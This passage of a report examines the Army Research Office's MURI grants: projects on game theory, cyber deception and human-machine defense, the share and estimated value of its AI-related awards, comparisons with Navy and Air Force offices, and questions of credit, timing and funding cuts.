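Each firm saves $1 million by not investing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for neither to invest. Each then loses $10 million, although each would lose only $7 million if both invested. Each underinvests because the other bears part of the loss. A subsidy of $2 million per firm would cut the price of protection to $5 million, and both would buy it. The total cost, including the subsidies, would fall from $20 million to $14 million.

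Liu's project, with the University of Southern California, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Los Angeles, is about games on networks, where a player's payoff depends on its links to others. The Army Research Office notes that security applications of game theory usually have one attacker and one defender. But real groups have members with ties to the other side, such as double agents, and there may be more than two sides.

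One of ARO's examples is a hostile group living among an ally's population. Many people there see the group as a threat but sympathize with its grievances. ARO suggests that a defender might try to influence public opinion while targeting members of the group, and that each success or failure would weaken or embolden the group. The team planned to combine a broad model of the population with a detailed one of the group, infer hidden links from incomplete data, and work out where in a network to intervene. Such models would be hard to check because nobody can rerun a conflict with a different strategy.

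### Deception and shared cyber defense

Tambe's project applies game theory to misleading intruders in a computer network. Suppose that an intruder gains 10 points by reaching a real machine and loses 3 by touching a decoy, because that reveals the intrusion. With one real machine and one decoy that look alike, the intruder gains 3.5 points on average. With four decoys, the average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3, or −0.4, so an intruder trying to maximize the average gain would stay away, even knowing how many decoys there were.

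Not every intruder calculates this way, so the team planned to model how intruders think and make decisions, which would let a defender tailor a deception to the person. It also planned to build systems that make deceptions convincing and monitor their effects, because a defender needs to know whether an intruder believes a deception before deciding what to do next.

The two FY2021 awards are about dividing the work of defense between people and software. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector flags all ten along with one in every thousand harmless events. It raises about 1,010 alarms a day, of which only 1% are real. If software blocked every flagged event, it would disrupt legitimate work about a thousand times a day. People would need about 84 hours to review one day's alarms at five minutes each.

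A sensible division of work would let software handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. For this to work, the software has to detect when its answers are uncertain, and people have to know when to trust it. In its topic, ARO also asked for "robust learning", since an opponent may try to cause errors with adversarial inputs. The Department of Defense list that includes Jha's project appears to show three Australian partners. Judging by its title, Koushanfar's project, in the separate Department of Defense list for that year, has a similar aim.

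### How people choose and what they tell each other

Jadbabaie's project, with Cornell, is about how people and machines make decisions with limited time, information or computing power, whereas a Nash equilibrium assumes that players always pick their best option. The project was one of eight awards for which ARO committed up to $50 million in FY2019, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army awards eight research grants to address complex challenges* (2019).

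ARO's full title for the topic is "From Bounded to Unbounded Rationality". A single theory can cover both kinds of rationality. In a standard model, the probability that a person chooses an option with payoff u is proportional to eᵏᵘ. If k is zero, the person picks at random. As k grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option.

In the two-firm game, with payoffs in millions of dollars and k = 1, each firm would invest 27% of the time, even though it would save $1 million by not investing. Each would lose about $9.2 million on average, less than the $10 million it loses when both firms choose perfectly. Because mistakes help both firms here, a policymaker who assumes perfectly rational players could misjudge how much help real ones need. One weakness of the model is that it treats errors as random, while people often err in consistent ways, such as by overrating a risk they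 have recently heard about.

Langbort's FY2020 project studies the information behind such choices and how it changes as it moves through a network. A simple model shows why the network's structure matters. Suppose two scouts estimate the number of vehicles in a convoy, one at 20 and the other at 80, and repeatedly revise their estimates after talking. Each time, the first gives 90% of the weight to their own view and 10% to the other's, while the second weighs both equally. They end up agreeing on 30, well below the average of 50, because the first scout has five times as much influence, whether or not they know more. The Department of Defense list gives the project's title but doesn't describe its methods, and "multimodal" in the title could refer to several kinds of data or several channels of communication.

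### Two-way control of living and artificial networks

For FY2025, ARO proposed a topic on linking cultured brain cells with artificial neural networks. Its title in the Office of Naval Research call is "Large-scale Bi-directional Control for Hybrid Adaptive Networks." Bi-directional control means that each network changes the other's behavior while responding to it.

Such loops can easily become unstable. If each network passes on 80% of any disturbance it receives, the disturbance shrinks to 64% of its size after one round trip and soon dies out. If each network instead amplifies it by 20%, it grows by 44% per round trip. Because both networks adapt, these percentages would shift over time, so a controller that was safe at first might not stay safe.

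## How much of ARO's MURI effort goes to AI, and what can be credited to it?

ARO published 69 MURI topics for FY2018 to FY2026, and about a fifth of them concern AI in a broad sense. The broad count in the table includes topics on learning, reasoning and decision-making by machines, on interacting agents, and on hardware or living networks that process information. It excludes topics that use machine learning only as a tool for another science. For example, an FY2023 project with the word "learned" in its title is about heat flow in polymers.

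The narrow count includes only topics about machines that learn, reason or act on their own. It excludes synchronization, network games, decision theory, information exchange in networks, the link between living and artificial networks, and optical hardware.

| Fiscal year | ARO topics | AI topics, broad | AI topics, narrow | ARO awards | AI awards, broad | AI awards, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
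| 2018 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 2022 | 7 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 8 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Total | 69 | 15 | 9 | 49 | 13 | 9 |

The figures come from the Department of Defense lists of winners and, for the three years with dashes, from the joint calls for proposals. On the broad count, AI accounts for 22% of topics and 27% of awards. Leaving out only synchronization changes little, giving 14 topics and 12 awards. The narrow count gives 13% of topics and 18% of awards.

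Including the missing FY2022 awards would lower AI's share of awards. If each of that year's seven topics produced one award, the broad share would be 23%.

AI's share of the topics fell while the field boomed, from 9 of 32 in FY2018–FY2021 to 6 of 37 in FY2022–FY2026 on the broad count. These numbers are too small to establish a lasting decline, and the share returned to a quarter in the last two years. But there is no sign in them that ARO has moved its MURI effort toward AI.

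One reason may be how ARO chooses topics. Its program managers work in nine scientific divisions and compete for seven or eight topic slots a year. The Army Research Office review names the managers behind each topic for FY2018 and FY2019. Four people wrote the four AI topics of those years, and none worked in the Computing Sciences Division. With so few people writing AI topics, one retirement or change of interest could noticeably alter how much AI research ARO supports through MURI.

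### What the awards are worth

The 13 awards in the broad count are worth roughly $76 million, not adjusted for inflation. The Department's lists give no sum for each project, so this estimate uses typical figures:

- nine awards from FY2018 to FY2021 at ARO's usual $6.25 million each, or $56 million;
- two smaller FY2021 awards at $2.5 million each, or $5 million;
- one award each from FY2023 and FY2024 at the three offices' averages of $7.1 million and $7.4 million, or $14.5 million.

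The smaller awards went to Koushanfar's project on cyber defense and Ching's on glial cells. After the Department of Defense announced the main FY2021 winners, it found another $10 million for four more teams from the same competition, according to its *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards*. All four were ARO teams and received three-year grants. Counting Koushanfar's and Ching's projects as full awards would overstate the total by about $7.5 million.

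The estimate could be too low or too high. The three offices' average award was larger than ARO's usual sum. *DoD to Issue $169M in University Research Grants* (Adams, 2018) reported 24 projects for FY2018, an average of about $7.0 million each. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* reported $185 million for 26 teams, an average of $7.1 million. Using those averages, and the similar one for FY2021, raises the estimate to about $82 million. However, ARO may not have used every option to extend. If it had ended all nine of the older full-size awards after three years, the total would be about $53 million.

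On the narrow count, the nine awards are worth about $50 million.

### What the Navy and Air Force offices sponsor

By the narrow rule, about 15 of ONR's 84 topics over the same nine years (18%) were about AI, as were about 5 of AFOSR's 70 (7%). These counts are based mainly on titles, and a few topics could be classified either way, but ONR appears to devote a larger share of its MURI topics to AI than ARO does.

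ONR has also sponsored most of the topics closest to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In FY2018 it funded a Carnegie Mellon project on machines that assess their own competence, such as a robot that estimates whether it can do a job before trying it. In FY2021 it funded a project on "verifiable robust AI", led by Mario Sznaier, under a topic on safe learning systems.

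For FY2024, ONR chose two teams to study learning and decision-making by many agents, led by Columbia and the University of Michigan, according to the Department of Defense. Both teams use game theory, which overlaps with ARO's earlier work on network games. In the FY2025 call, ONR asked for research on the safety of autonomous systems in changing conditions.

ONR's FY2026 topic is the evaluation and monitoring of large generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content. Evaluation is hard partly because tests can miss rare failures. For example, a model that fails on 0.3% of requests would have about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Monitoring after release could catch some of those failures, if the monitor can recognize them.

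AFOSR has offered fewer such topics. In FY2018 it funded a University of Texas project on control systems that learn during operation and whose behavior engineers can verify. For FY2026 it proposed "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems", the only topic in that year's call whose title mentions ethics.

ARO's FY2020 awards on adversarial inputs and certifiable reasoning are safety-related, since both aim at systems that people can rely on. But ARO has not offered a MURI topic on evaluating large generative models, so a reader who looked only at ARO would underestimate the Department's interest in AI safety.

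### How much credit MURI deserves

Grant acknowledgements are weak evidence that an award caused a result. Papers often name several funders, as Li and colleagues' study of clustering robots does. If each funder counts the paper as its own, their combined totals include it several times. Dividing the credit equally avoids this but is arbitrary, since one grant may have paid for the experiments and another for a single conference trip.

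It's also unclear what a team would have done without the money. Teams win MURI awards because they already have good ideas and strong records, and many could find other funding. They might have done the same work later, on a smaller scale, or with fewer partners.

A better test would compare teams that barely won with teams that barely lost. The FY2023 competition, for example, left 59 unsuccessful finalists. If the narrow winners each published 20 papers on their subject after the competition and the narrow losers 15, the awards' effect would be about five papers per team, not 20. Papers are a crude measure, but the same comparison would work for patents, new collaborations or methods that the Army adopted. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the offices keep proposals confidential. The Department could run it, or give an independent evaluator access to the proposals.

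The Army Research Office's 2018 record mentions former biennial reviews of its divisions and an outside assessment by the National Research Council, but does not include their findings. A favorable review of a division would not show what the MURI teams had added, because the divisions also manage single-investigator grants.

The U.S. Army's clearest claim of success in AI is the brain-signal algorithm, but outsiders cannot easily check how much MURI contributed to it without a confirmed link to a particular award. The Department's other recent examples are mostly in physics, chemistry and materials. In its FY2026 announcement, as reproduced by Newsroom America, it credits MURI with advances in solid-acid fuel cells, nanoscale X-ray imaging and the self-assembled materials that led to microcontact printing, a way of stamping tiny patterns onto a surface.

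The absence of AI from that list is weak evidence about the quality of the AI projects, because officials pick examples for publicity and important uses can take decades to appear. Microcontact printing dates from the early 1990s, while most of ARO's AI awards are less than ten years old.

Papers also don't reflect one of the program's main products, trained people. Barton Halpern, then ARO's director, said in the Army's FY2021 statement that MURI projects help train students in fields important to the Department. A student who learns to combine neuroscience with machine learning may do their most useful work years later, for another employer and without acknowledging a MURI.

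### Can a five-year project keep up?

ARO describes its work as often 20 to 30 years away from use in an Army system. On that timescale, a year's delay matters less than choosing a good problem. Li and colleagues' proof about when particles cluster will remain correct whichever AI model is popular. MURI teams can also publish openly and bring together specialists who would rarely work for the same company, such as a roboticist and a mathematician.

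The objection is that AI can change greatly before a project starts. ARO published its FY2023 topic on memory and deep learning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and the Department of Defense announced the winners on 21 March 2023. Agrawal's team therefore began a project planned around a description of deep learning's weaknesses written before ChatGPT's release. A five-year project from that competition would run into 2028.

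This delay most harms projects that try to improve the performance of current systems. A company may solve the problem, or make it irrelevant, before the first students finish their degrees. Theory is safer, though less so than when ARO made the first awards in the table, because AI systems can now also produce proofs.

Teams have some room to adapt, because program managers have considerable discretion over how they manage each project. ARO can also fund new subjects faster through other programs. It accepts proposals for single-investigator grants all year, and these usually last three years, so about a third of that money becomes available for new subjects annually. It also funds nine-month trials of risky ideas. These programs suit questions that may soon be out of date better, but a typical grant supports only one or two professors.

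The difference in scale between ARO and the largest technology companies is harder to overcome. Those companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development. One with a budget of $30 billion spends about $82 million a day, roughly the high estimate for all 13 ARO awards. Much of that budget goes to product development rather than basic research, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Still, ARO can't expect to compete by training larger models. Its money is more likely to matter where companies have little reason to invest, such as robots too small to carry a processor.

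### Less money and closer scrutiny

MURI shrank sharply in FY2026, when the three offices' total was 32% less than in FY2024. Both the total and the number of awards were lower than in FY2018 and in every year from FY2020 to FY2024. The FY2022 total in this comparison is the $195 million that UC San Diego reported.

ARO offered seven topics in FY2024 and eight in both FY2025 and FY2026, while AFOSR's list fell from nine in FY2024 to five in FY2026. The number of topics does not show how the three offices shared the reduction in awards.

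Universities also face closer scrutiny of their foreign ties. Under the FY2026 call, the Department of Defense can ask for updated information about researchers' other funding throughout a project, and it may stop paying as a result. The Department cites lists of prohibited entities, including Chinese military companies operating in the United States, in its rules for reviewing fundamental research. It also describes international collaboration as important to scientific progress.

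In October 2026 the Department ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The order covers far more than MURI, but it could affect MURI projects because most teams span several universities, and losing one partner could leave a gap in the research plan.
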